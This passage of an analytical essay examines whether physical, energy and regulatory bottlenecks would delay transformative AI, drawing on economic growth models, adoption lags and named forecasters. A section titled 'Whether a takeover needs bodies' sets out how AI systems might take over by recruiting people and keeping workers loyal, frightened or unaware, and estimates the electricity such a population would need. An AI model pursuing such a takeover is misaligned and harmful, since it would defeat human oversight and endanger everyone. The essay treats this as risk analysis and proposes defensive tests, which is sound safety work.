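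The evidence for the model comes from American industry since 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so the economy gained mainly by moving more tasks to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

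Those estimates depend on how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. Jones and Tonetti got those numbers by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That correction would undermine the historical case for how fast machines relieve weak links, though not the reasoning about weak links itself.

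Jones and Tonetti then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is best read as the point where the model breaks down. They mark the draft as preliminary, and Jones's slides from May 2026 show higher growth in the fast simulation, reaching 13% by 2040 and still accelerating.

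Even this model, which sceptics of fast growth like to cite, can pass Cotra's threshold of 20% a year before 2060, depending on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can also do the last 5%, growth explodes.

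Growth statistics would not help tell these futures apart. In the slower simulation, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in stagnation look the same for about 75 years. To find out which path the world is on, someone would have to check directly whether machines are starting to do the hard tasks.

A shortage of robots restrains an activity only to the extent that the activity is physical, so a physical shortage may delay danger less than it delays growth. The formula shows this when applied to a single activity instead of the whole economy. If 99% of the cost of a hacking operation is cognitive work, then at the same pessimistic elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work multiplies the amount of hacking by about seven, compared with 1.18 for the economy, though the hacking wouldn't necessarily become more dangerous.

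### What remote work alone would add

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* addresses almost the same question as Jones and Tonetti but reaches a far larger estimate. It uses a United States government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled about 34% of these tasks as ones a person could do entirely from home with a computer. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, so automating remote work would mostly remove parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

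The calculation then multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that half of the people AI displaces move into work that still has to be done in person. The estimates below all concern roughly a third of the economy's work.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | 1.18 times |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
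| Jones and Tonetti | 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| Epoch AI, pessimistic | 0.5 | About 2 times |
| Epoch AI, optimistic | 10 | More than 10 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the two approaches give nearly the same result. Without the movement of displaced workers, Epoch AI's figure would also be about 1.5. Over ten years, its pessimistic case means growth of about 7% a year, and its optimistic case more than 25%. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the elasticity between remote and on-site work, which nobody has measured directly.

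Epoch AI's case for a high value rests partly on the pandemic. About a third of American workers suddenly went remote, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may reflect people who stopped working altogether. This seems weak evidence, because the people who ran farms, warehouses and power stations mostly kept going in. The pandemic showed that many office tasks could be done from home, but it didn't show that more office work can make up for less farming.

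Epoch AI considers a similar explanation, that many more tasks could be done remotely than its labels suggest, and replies that automating them would then have a very large effect. That is right, but with an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise tenfold only if remote tasks made up 90% of the economy.

Its other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, which points to an elasticity of perhaps 4 after correcting for publication bias. Skilled work isn't the same as remote work, though, since surgeons are highly skilled but have to work in person.

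Spending on remote work could settle within years whether the elasticity is above or below 1. As AI makes remote work cheap, the share of national income spent on it will fall if the elasticity is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. American farming shrank to 1–2% of GDP as it became more productive, whereas British textiles grew into a key part of the economy after mechanisation. The share needs careful interpretation because AI will also take on new tasks, which pushes its share up. Computing hardware and software have become vastly cheaper since 1985, yet in Jones's slides their share of American output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5%.

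How quickly displaced workers change occupations also matters. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models people who lose cognitive work and must look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. If office workers take years to become electricians, workers for physical jobs stay scarce for longer than Epoch AI assumes.

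### Whether physical work stays scarce

All these figures are based on physical work staying roughly fixed or people supplying more of it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers the long run, when neither is true any longer. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must either expand or become endlessly more valuable for the economy to keep growing. His likely examples include producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and feeding people. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level without limiting growth.

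Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He proves that machines will then eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may keep some of the rest. If one kind of bottleneck work were left to people, the output of other work would keep growing, and an extra unit of the scarce work would eventually be worth any finite amount of computing needed to produce it. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, the economy grows at the same rate as its computing power.

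Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines to do physical work, and he uses "computing" to mean a bundle of computing and energy. Moravec's paradox is an old observation in robotics that many things any toddler can do easily are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to Restrepo's theory. If even one essential physical task would take infinite computing, people keep doing it however many data centres there are. If computing is limited, a very large finite requirement is enough to keep people doing the task.

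Neither version comes with a date, so a threat model can't take a deadline from them. They do help with another question, which is whose bottlenecks matter. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades:

- caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate deal
- playing professional sport.

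An AI population that meant to outlast humanity could skip most of that list, along with feeding and sheltering people, but it would still need to do the rewiring. It would have fewer weak links than the human economy, but almost all of them would be physical tasks.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor similarly suggests that a growing industrial empire may not need the tasks that resist automation. Bayesian Investor predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. The blogger guesses this will happen around the end of this decade, and reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later.

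The post argues that AI has learned to carry skills from one task to another, so robots now mostly need more computing, more data and ordinary hardware engineering. It cites two robot-learning projects in which better software made up for clumsy hardware. It also notes that Jones's data end somewhere between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

Bayesian Investor's main reason for expecting speed is weaker. It claims that the rapid growth METR has measured in the length of tasks AI can complete "generalizes to physical tasks", but METR's measurements concern work at a computer. A program can try a coding task thousands of times overnight, starting from a clean copy after each failure, whereas a robot that drops a pan of oil has to clean the floor before it tries again. Epoch AI wrote in the study of remote work that robots able to clean an ordinary suburban house still appeared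 years away.

Jones cites the self-driving car as a precedent for slow progress, because more than 20 years have passed since the American military sponsored a driverless race in 2005. Cars were already cheap, reliable and mass-produced, so the hardware didn't hold self-driving back. That fits Cotra's suspicion that software is the main limit on robots, and it means that better AI could help a great deal. But the case also shows how long it can take to get from a machine that sometimes manages a task to one that people trust to do it every day.

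Performance in places a robot has never seen would be much better evidence that it is general-purpose than a demonstration in its developer's kitchen. If robots could repair unfamiliar wiring or clear unfamiliar blockages for weeks at a time, at less than the cost of a worker, Bayesian Investor's date would look reasonable. Lee's date would look reasonable if robots still needed a technician nearby in the early 2030s.

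### Robots that build robots

Building enough robots is harder than building one good one. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, thinks the number of robots could grow very quickly because robots can staff the factories that make them. Its researchers call this the industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. In the first, people do the physical work under AI direction. The second is autonomous replicators, meaning machines and factories that together can make more of themselves. The third, which is more speculative, is manufacturing with atomic precision.

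Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes how to estimate the speed of economic growth after AGI. National statistical agencies publish input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from the others. A researcher can use these tables to calculate how fast all industries together could reproduce themselves if labour cost nothing and they reinvested their output. By this method, the economy could double roughly once a year, and Forethought argues that this estimate holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

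Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth 2.5 years of output. Each dollar of buildings and equipment therefore yields about 40 cents of output a year, while 5% of the capital wears out. On these rough figures, if the economy reinvested all of its output and had free labour to match, capital would grow by 35% a year and double in about 2.3 years. Doubling every year, as the claim requires, would take $1.05 of output per dollar of capital, more than two and a half times as much.

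That is conceivable, since robots could run machines through the night, and much of today's capital consists of buildings meant to last for decades. Forethought argues that people in a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. But growth depends as much on the rate of reinvestment as on the robots. If people went on consuming 80% of output, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the same capital would grow by only 3% a year. Forethought expects competition to make such low reinvestment unstable, because a country that reinvests more will soon overtake one that doesn't.

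Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set. Weekly doubling could only be brief, since a year of it would multiply the starting amount by more than four quadrillion.

How soon robots become numerous depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose factories can make 100,000 general-purpose robots in some year. If output doubles annually, they will make about 100 million a year a decade later. If it doubles every 2.3 years, reaching that level takes 23 years. Lee's guess of 10 to 20 years from a working robot to a plentiful supply falls between the timelines implied by Forethought's rate and this slower one, so he and the optimists are closer on this point than their overall forecasts suggest.

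The industrial explosion is itself a route to dangerous power, because a country or company that out-produces everyone else can also out-arm them. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with a quarter of world output and everyone else grew by 3% a year, annual doubling would put it ahead of all the others combined in under two years. At 35% annual growth it would need about four years, and at 13%, the rate that Jones's fast simulation reaches by 2040, about twelve. Shortages of physical inputs would delay both this threat and growth, so a milestone based on growth would give some warning, though perhaps not much.

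The key measure is the number of human hours that go into each new robot, including work by miners, parts suppliers and repair crews. If that number fell by half every year or two, the explosion would be under way long before it appeared in GDP. If it levelled off because some component still needed careful manual work, that component would be the kind of weak link Jones and Tonetti describe.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, stands between these camps. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and asks how much it could achieve. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five limits:

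- experiments take real time
- some problems need data that nobody has yet
- some systems are intrinsically complex
- people may resist change, or have to stay involved
- physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, as Forethought does, but like the economists he thinks this won't matter as much as people imagine. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a footnote to his essay in which he writes that "non-intelligence factors" will eventually limit the effect of smarter AI. The post objects that he is really picturing top human experts who think a hundred times faster, and that he gives no argument that progress would stop there.

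Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* later uses the same description of "powerful AI" for the level at which he begins to worry about civilisation. The five limits don't protect people equally from every risk. An engineered virus would need experiments that take time, and a plan to steer a whole society would run into complexity and resistance. But an attacker looking for a flaw in a program can build a copy of it and test that at machine speed, without waiting for any of the five limits. They therefore slow medicine, manufacturing and some attacks a good deal, but hardly slow other attacks.

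### Electricity for a billion copies

Bayesian Investor expects weak links to persist after 2030, but thinks they will look more like energy than like human labour. Data centres are where that would show. The International Energy Agency put their electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, and it reached about 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

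Suppose that one copy of an AI system, working at human speed, draws 1 kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. A billion copies running all year would use

1,000,000,000 × 1 kW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 TWh

This is about 18 times what all data centres used in 2025. If a copy needs only 100 watts, the total is 876 TWh, or about 1.8 times 2025 use. If data centres' electricity use grew 17% a year, it would reach the larger figure in a little over 18 years and the smaller one in less than four. Both estimates assume that no power goes to the work data centres do now.

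A tenfold change in one assumption therefore moves the problem from the 2040s to this decade, and the real uncertainty is wider than tenfold. Davidson's estimate that it takes ten chips to match a human brain suggests several kilowatts per copy, since a data-centre chip draws several hundred watts. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. On those numbers, all the world's computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than a billion.

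Comparisons with the brain may be the wrong guide to how much power AI needs. Nobody knows whether AI has to perform as many calculations as a brain to do the same job. A chip that serves a language model handles many conversations at once, so the power per conversation is much lower than the power per chip. The electricity AI uses to finish a task that takes a skilled person an hour would be a more useful measure than another estimate of the brain's calculations, and developers could publish it.

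The time it takes to build power stations, lines and data centres is more likely to hold back AI than the price of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an AI copy that draws 1 kilowatt and replaces an eight-hour working day uses 80 cents of electricity. Firms would readily pay even ten times that, but greater demand doesn't make transformers arrive sooner.

Epoch AI describes an economy ten times larger, which would have tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. Ten billion of them at 1 kilowatt each would use 87,600 TWh a year, nearly three times the electricity the world now generates. At 100 watts each, they would use 8,760 TWh. Growth on that scale requires digital workers that use little power, a huge expansion of the grid, or both.

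Much of the harm people fear from AI would take far less electricity than transforming the economy. A one-gigawatt site could run a million copies of an AI system at 1 kilowatt each, or ten million at 100 watts. A million expert AI hackers working without rest would be a serious problem, and at 1 kilowatt each they would use under 2% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. A power shortage could therefore delay a transformed economy by many years without delaying this kind of harm much. It would also concentrate the copies in fewer places, which might make them easier to monitor.

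### Whether a takeover needs bodies

Karnofsky has argued that AI systems wouldn't need bodies to defeat humanity. They could get people to act for them, as Carlsmith also suggests, and could operate some equipment remotely. He imagines several hundred million copies of a human-level system running on the computers that trained the first one. His argument relies on their number and their working together, and doesn't require any copy to be smarter than a person.

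At 1 kilowatt each, 300 million AI copies would use about 2,600 TWh in a year, more than five times what all data centres used in 2025. At 100 watts each they would use about 260 TWh, and today's data centres draw enough power to run them if they did nothing else. So either each copy must use little power, or the argument has to work with a much smaller population. It may well do so, since groups of far fewer than a million conspirators have seized countries.

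It is unclear how long AI systems could rely on people to do their physical work, because the people who keep power stations running can also shut them down. A takeover without robots would have to prevent this by keeping the workers loyal, frightened or unaware that there is anything to resist. The workers' leverage would be limited, however, because cutting the power to a data centre that runs hospitals and banks would hurt everybody, and nobody could be sure that no copies of the AI systems were running elsewhere.

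Researchers could test Karnofsky's argument by having AI systems hire people online for harmless pieces of a larger physical project, and recording how often those people work out what the project is or refuse to continue. If people rarely refused even when the pieces looked suspicious, his argument would be stronger. To test defences, grid operators could rehearse disconnecting a large data centre and see whether they can do it quickly without causing a wider blackout.

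On Cotra's account, AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could cause extinction. Economists' work on bottlenecks is therefore more useful for assessing extinction than for assessing hacking or persuasion. A machine economy would have weak links like any other. Even with plenty of electricity and millions of robots, it would gradually break down if it couldn't make the bearings for its turbines or the lenses for its chip factories.

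Electricity looks like one of the easier parts of the supply chain to secure. A million AI copies need only a gigawatt. Robots would need more, but a population of that size could run on a small part of today's grid for as long as it could maintain it. Automating the full range of suppliers is harder, because modern chips depend on thousands of specialised ones. Lee gives the example of a particular mine in Chile, where an AI that had automated everything else would still need somebody.

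Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might invent new physical technology, which could replace much of this supply chain. Forethought's autonomous replicators would be a step in that direction. No factory has yet copied itself from raw materials, so the possibility rests on an argument about what very capable AI could invent. People who doubt that AI will become that capable have no reason to accept this argument.

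Evidence on self-sufficiency will probably build up gradually. Operators of mines, power stations and chip plants could each report the longest time their site has run, repairs included, with nobody there. A full year would be impressive for a power station, but it would be weak evidence of self-sufficiency if people still made the spare parts. The measurement should cover the whole supply chain, from ore to finished chip. If any part still needs a human to make it, the AI population that depends on the chain can last only as long as the stock of that part.

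## Regulation and adoption speed

Physical constraints such as mines and power stations limit what AI can do, and so do people, because an organisation has to decide to use AI, rearrange its work and, in some fields, get permission first. Almost everyone agrees that this delays useful work such as drafting contracts or designing medicines, but people disagree about whether laws and habits delay dangerous uses as much. If they do, a society that adopts AI slowly has extra time to prepare, but otherwise it could face dangerous AI while its offices still run much as they do today.

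### How American factories took up electric motors

New technologies spread slowly, partly because people try them on something unimportant before relying on them. To get most of the benefit, they may then have to redesign their work, buy equipment and train staff, and they may need a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, partly because earlier technologies also spread slowly. The precedent economists have studied most closely is the electrification of American factories.

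According to David (1990), Edison and Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and Edison's generating stations in New York and London followed in 1881. Electric motors were driving factory machinery a couple of years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Devine (1983) puts the share from steam engines at around 80% at that time. Electric motors reached about half by 1920 and 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

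In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why installing electric motors achieved so little at first. Many firms began with "group drive", in which one motor turned a section of shafting that ran several machines, so they kept the shafts and the building designed to support them. The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without stopping the others.

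A firm whose steam plant still worked had little reason to pay for such a factory, so many held off until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good. Politics affected the pace too. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–1917, partly because utility regulation had largely moved from town governments to the states, which let utilities build regional networks. Industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were also 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which David and Wright connect with the end of mass immigration from Europe.

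The benefits then arrived quickly. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Someone who judged the electric motor by productivity figures in 1910 would have badly underestimated it.

Firms that use AI today may be at the stage of group drive. A law office that gives each clerk a chatbot but keeps the procedures it designed for clerks is like a factory that installed electric motors but kept its drive shafts. The office could be redesigned faster than the factory, since rewriting a procedure takes less time than putting up a building. But its work also depends on contracts, professional rules and people's training, which can last as long as a building.

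### Lags across many technologies

Electrification could be an unusually slow case, so economists have looked at many technologies together. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimates an average of 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, add recent digital and renewable-energy technologies and find an average of 41 years. In their data, the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000.

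These figures measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not how soon a usable technology comes into wide use. Researchers infer the arrival date from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, use climbs steeply just after arrival and then settles into a slower trend, so a country where use is still climbing steeply must have got the technology recently. A separate quantity, intensity, measures how heavily a country uses the technology after it arrives. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively (53%) as advanced ones.

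The distinction matters for AI because an impact-defined milestone depends mostly on intensity of use. A new chatbot arrives in most countries on the day its developer releases it, so its lag by this method could be close to zero even if hardly anyone used it for serious work. The average also includes many countries far behind the leader. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. If a threat requires only one country to use AI heavily, the leader's pace matters more than the average.

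Within one country, the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. Economists usually write it as

share at time *t* = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

where *L* is the final share, *a* sets the date and *b* sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4 ÷ *b* years. If electric motors were heading for 100% of factory power, going from 5% in 1900 to 50% in 1919 implies a *b* of about 0.155, or 28 years from 10% to 90%. The same calculation applied to AI needs data on how many firms use it, and those data now exist.

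### What the adoption figures measure

In US Census Bureau surveys that asked the same question, about 18% of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. On an S-curve that ends at 100%, this implies a *b* of about 0.38, so the rise from 10% to 90% would take 12 years, and half of all firms would be using AI by the end of 2029. This rise would be more than twice as fast as electrification. However, two survey results are weak evidence for a curve. Because of rounding alone, the rise could take anywhere from about 9 to 16 years, and some firms may never adopt AI.

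The Census figure also counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. A firm of 50 counts if one person uses AI for an hour a week, although that is only one of the firm's 2,000 weekly working hours. The electrification figures were much stricter, because they measured the share of machine power that came from electric motors. A factory with one electric motor and a hundred steam-driven machines would have barely affected them.

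The closest equivalent for offices is the share of work hours in which people use AI, which surveys of workers can estimate. It better reflects how deeply AI has entered working life than the share of firms using AI does, but it doesn't measure how much work AI completes. It counts the whole afternoon when a lawyer keeps a chatbot open, though she may get little from it, and it misses the work an agent does overnight. The share could even fall as AI does more work independently.

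Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, which shows that a technology can now reach the public very fast. But that count includes casual uses, such as looking up a recipe, and doesn't measure whether employers have changed how they operate. It is closer to a measure of what economists call arrival (when a technology first comes into use) than of intensity (how much it is used).

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, is more informative about large companies. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share that reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This could be because agents are at the group-drive stage, with companies investing before the redesign that makes the investment profitable, or because the agents aren't very good. The survey results fit both explanations, and the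 profit figures depend on managers' judgment of how much of their profit is due to AI.

None of these measures shows whether AI can do something dangerous. For example, if an attacker used an AI agent to break into a bank, one measure would rise by one user and the others would not change.

### Barnett's case for delay

In 2021, the forecaster Matthew Barnett argued for long timelines, partly on the basis of historical lags. He also thought that people overestimated how general recent AI was, just as people in the 1950s and 1960s had read too much into progress at chess. He expected regulation to slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear power. Given all this, he found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years.

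One objection was that this reasoning would apply to any new technology. Smartphones and reusable rockets also face adoption lag and regulation, but people don't add 50 years to their forecasts for them. Someone could also have made the same argument in 1981 and forecast 2031, which was only ten years away by 2021. Adoption lag and regulation are reasons to move a forecast later, but they don't determine how much later.

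A deeper objection is that AI could arrive as a drop-in worker. An ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and choose to do so. But an AI that could do almost every part of a job better and more cheaply than a person would be like a brilliant immigrant with many skills, who could find work within weeks. It might not even need an employer, since it could start companies, sell their products and invest the profits in more companies.

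The electric motor shows a weakness in this reply. Group drive was also a drop-in technology, because the motor fitted into a factory built for steam, yet it spread slowly and brought modest gains. Firms would have a much stronger reason to adopt drop-in workers quickly, because each one would save a whole salary, while the motor saved mainly on power. Even if they did, they could still take years to learn how to organise a company that no longer needs to suit people.

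A drop-in AI worker, like a brilliant immigrant, would still need permission to do some jobs. A hospital can't let an unlicensed surgeon operate, however skilled she is, and under most present laws a company run by AI would need people to own it and sign for it. Customers and regulators may also want to see a long record of good performance first. Driverless cars have had to build such a record, even when they behaved well on nearly every trip. Drop-in workers therefore remove some causes of delay, mainly the shortage of skills and the need for redesign, but leave these in place.

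AI that can fill every office job may not arrive all at once. It will probably be able to fill some of those jobs first, and firms will have started reorganising around it before it can fill the rest. That would shorten the remaining adoption lag but make the start of the transformation harder to date.

Supporters of fast adoption often argue that countries have no choice, because if one country lets AI do the work of millions of people, firms elsewhere will have to match its costs or go out of business. This pressure falls on firms, but the people who write the rules may lose nothing when an industry shrinks. Barnett pointed out that many countries had kept nuclear power heavily regulated even though they would have gained from cheaper electricity. His critics doubted that better rules would have made nuclear power that cheap.

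The other half of the reply to Barnett is that AI research is hard to regulate. Developing AGI may consist mostly of writing and testing code inside a company, with little contact with the public. It is much harder for politicians to interest voters in an algorithm that a few engineers are testing in an office than in one that decides what voters see online. Much of the work also depends on open-source software and published papers, which no government has found a practical way to control. By this argument, regulation could keep AI out of hospitals for years while delaying a laboratory's development of a dangerous system by less than a month.

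### Barnett's revisions

Within about two years, Barnett reduced the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10, in *Updating my AI timelines*, written at the end of 2022. His median date for transformative AI became 2047, and the single most likely date was around 2035. He had found that language models could reason better than he had believed, and his own forecasting model gave a median of 2037. He still thought people underrated the argument that regulation would cause delays.

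He defined the milestone as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar significance. His 2047 forecast allows for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he had misunderstood the whole subject. Without these allowances, he would have leaned toward betting on a date before 2039. They added roughly eight years, far less than the decades he had once expected.

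He also wrote that AI could probably be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" well before it could raise growth above 30%. His 2047 date is therefore not an estimate of how long governments have to prepare.

In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett gave a median estimate of 20 to 30 years away after accounting for all the delays. One reply was that the effect of regulation is so uncertain that forecasters should leave a significant chance of almost no delay. This is a fair point, because a median can hide that chance. If there is a 40% chance that regulation causes no delay and a 60% chance that it causes a ten-year delay, the median delay is ten years, but someone who planned for a ten-year delay would be wrong 40% of the time.

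By the time Barnett debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Epoch AI's podcast, much of their disagreement was about AI itself. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes Barnett as hopeful that training could fix AI's weakness at carrying out long plans. Erdil replied that earlier breakthroughs had come while developers increased computing power by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, an increase they may be unable to repeat.

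### Revenue as a measure of progress

Someone who doubts that drop-in workers are close can ask how much money AI would earn if they existed. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates this for all remote work. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, but Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

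He then compares that with the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the AI industry. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in 7–8 years. Erdil expects growth to slow well before that. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

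So far, Nvidia's growth has been closer to the fast path. It reported $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier, which is an annual rate of about $385 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take 5.7 more doublings, which would happen in 2032 at one doubling a year. It would take until about 2042 under the milder slowdown that Erdil considers most plausible, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. His median could still be right, but it depends on a slowdown that hasn't begun.

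Revenue may understate how much work AI has automated, because AI could do the work for much less than people earn. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of human wages, it would bring in $2 trillion, which is fewer than three doublings from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's revenue could also overstate automation, because its customers buy chips in the hope of future demand.

Erdil's second argument for 20 years is based on computing power. He expects that by then, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres would buy about 10²⁶ calculations a second. That is around ten times the total for all human brains, if one brain performs 10¹⁵ a second. This ratio depends on a low estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁶, the low end of the range Restrepo cites, the data centres would roughly match the human total, and at 10¹⁸ they would provide about an eightieth of it.

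The main alternative to Erdil's view is that AI will speed up AI research and so outpace every revenue trend. Erdil thinks research is about as hard to automate as other remote work and needs computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms becomes ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He doesn't consider his arguments for this very strong, and says such an acceleration is about as likely as not if they fail.

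For a threat model, that 10% deserves more attention than his median, which concerns the day when AI can do all remote work.

### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

Erdil expects very fast growth eventually, once AI has automated much of the economy. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts even that. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2%, people would be about 16% richer after 30 years than they would be without AI. He says his view does not come from pessimism about the models, so better test scores alone would not change his mind.

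Much of Cowen's case is about who has to adopt AI. A large part of the American economy consists of government and subsidised sectors that change slowly, and he gives university faculty senates as an example. By Baumol's reasoning, these sectors will also take up a growing share of the economy. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, but more slowly than people in the industry think.

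Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one weak performer can hold back a whole team. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. It succeeds 59% of the time. If AI makes four of the steps perfect and a person still does the fifth, the success rate rises to 90%, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it. He expects people to become the weak performers soon, which would waste much of later models' extra intelligence.

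The obvious objection to this argument is that a drop-in AI worker could also do the fifth step. Firms would then have a growing incentive to remove the person, and the model would predict a jump instead of a plateau. Cowen's reasoning holds as long as law, custom or the AI's own weaknesses keep a person in each team. Slow sectors also can't always protect themselves. A faculty senate that refuses to adopt AI can't stop students from leaving for a cheaper competitor that uses it, unless the law gives existing universities control over degrees.

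In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander accepts that adoption is hard and starts from the roughly 20 years that personal computers took to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He expects AI to be faster because it can help with its own adoption. Companies that bought computers needed a technical department and specialist software, but capable AI could do that work itself and even train the staff. He attributes almost all the chance of a lag longer than ten years to regulation. But he notes that regulators held up Waymo's driverless cars for only about five years, and he expects that AI's success in jobs that need no approval will persuade regulators to allow it in others.

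Finally, Cowen points out that American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year, despite major technological change, and that financial markets aren't pricing in a rapid transformation. The growth record is a good reason to require strong evidence for a forecast of 20% growth. It is weaker evidence against catastrophe, as Kokotajlo's example of European conquest suggests, and market prices may not reflect the risk of a disaster after which nobody could collect on a winning bet.

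### Rules on deployment and rules on development

None of these forecasts separates rules on deployment from rules on development. Deployment rules control what people may use an AI system for, while development rules control how a company trains, tests and guards a model, whether or not it has any customers. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds, which take effect on different dates.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses mainly govern deployment. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, assessing credit applications, and running AI in medical devices. Companies have to manage the risks, keep records and ensure that a person can oversee the system. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

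The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Developers must document how they built it, and for the most capable models they must also assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. As of October 2026, the rules on models are in force, while most of the rules on risky uses are more than a year away. One would expect the opposite order if politicians could regulate only what voters see. The duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far they cover a model that its developer never releases.

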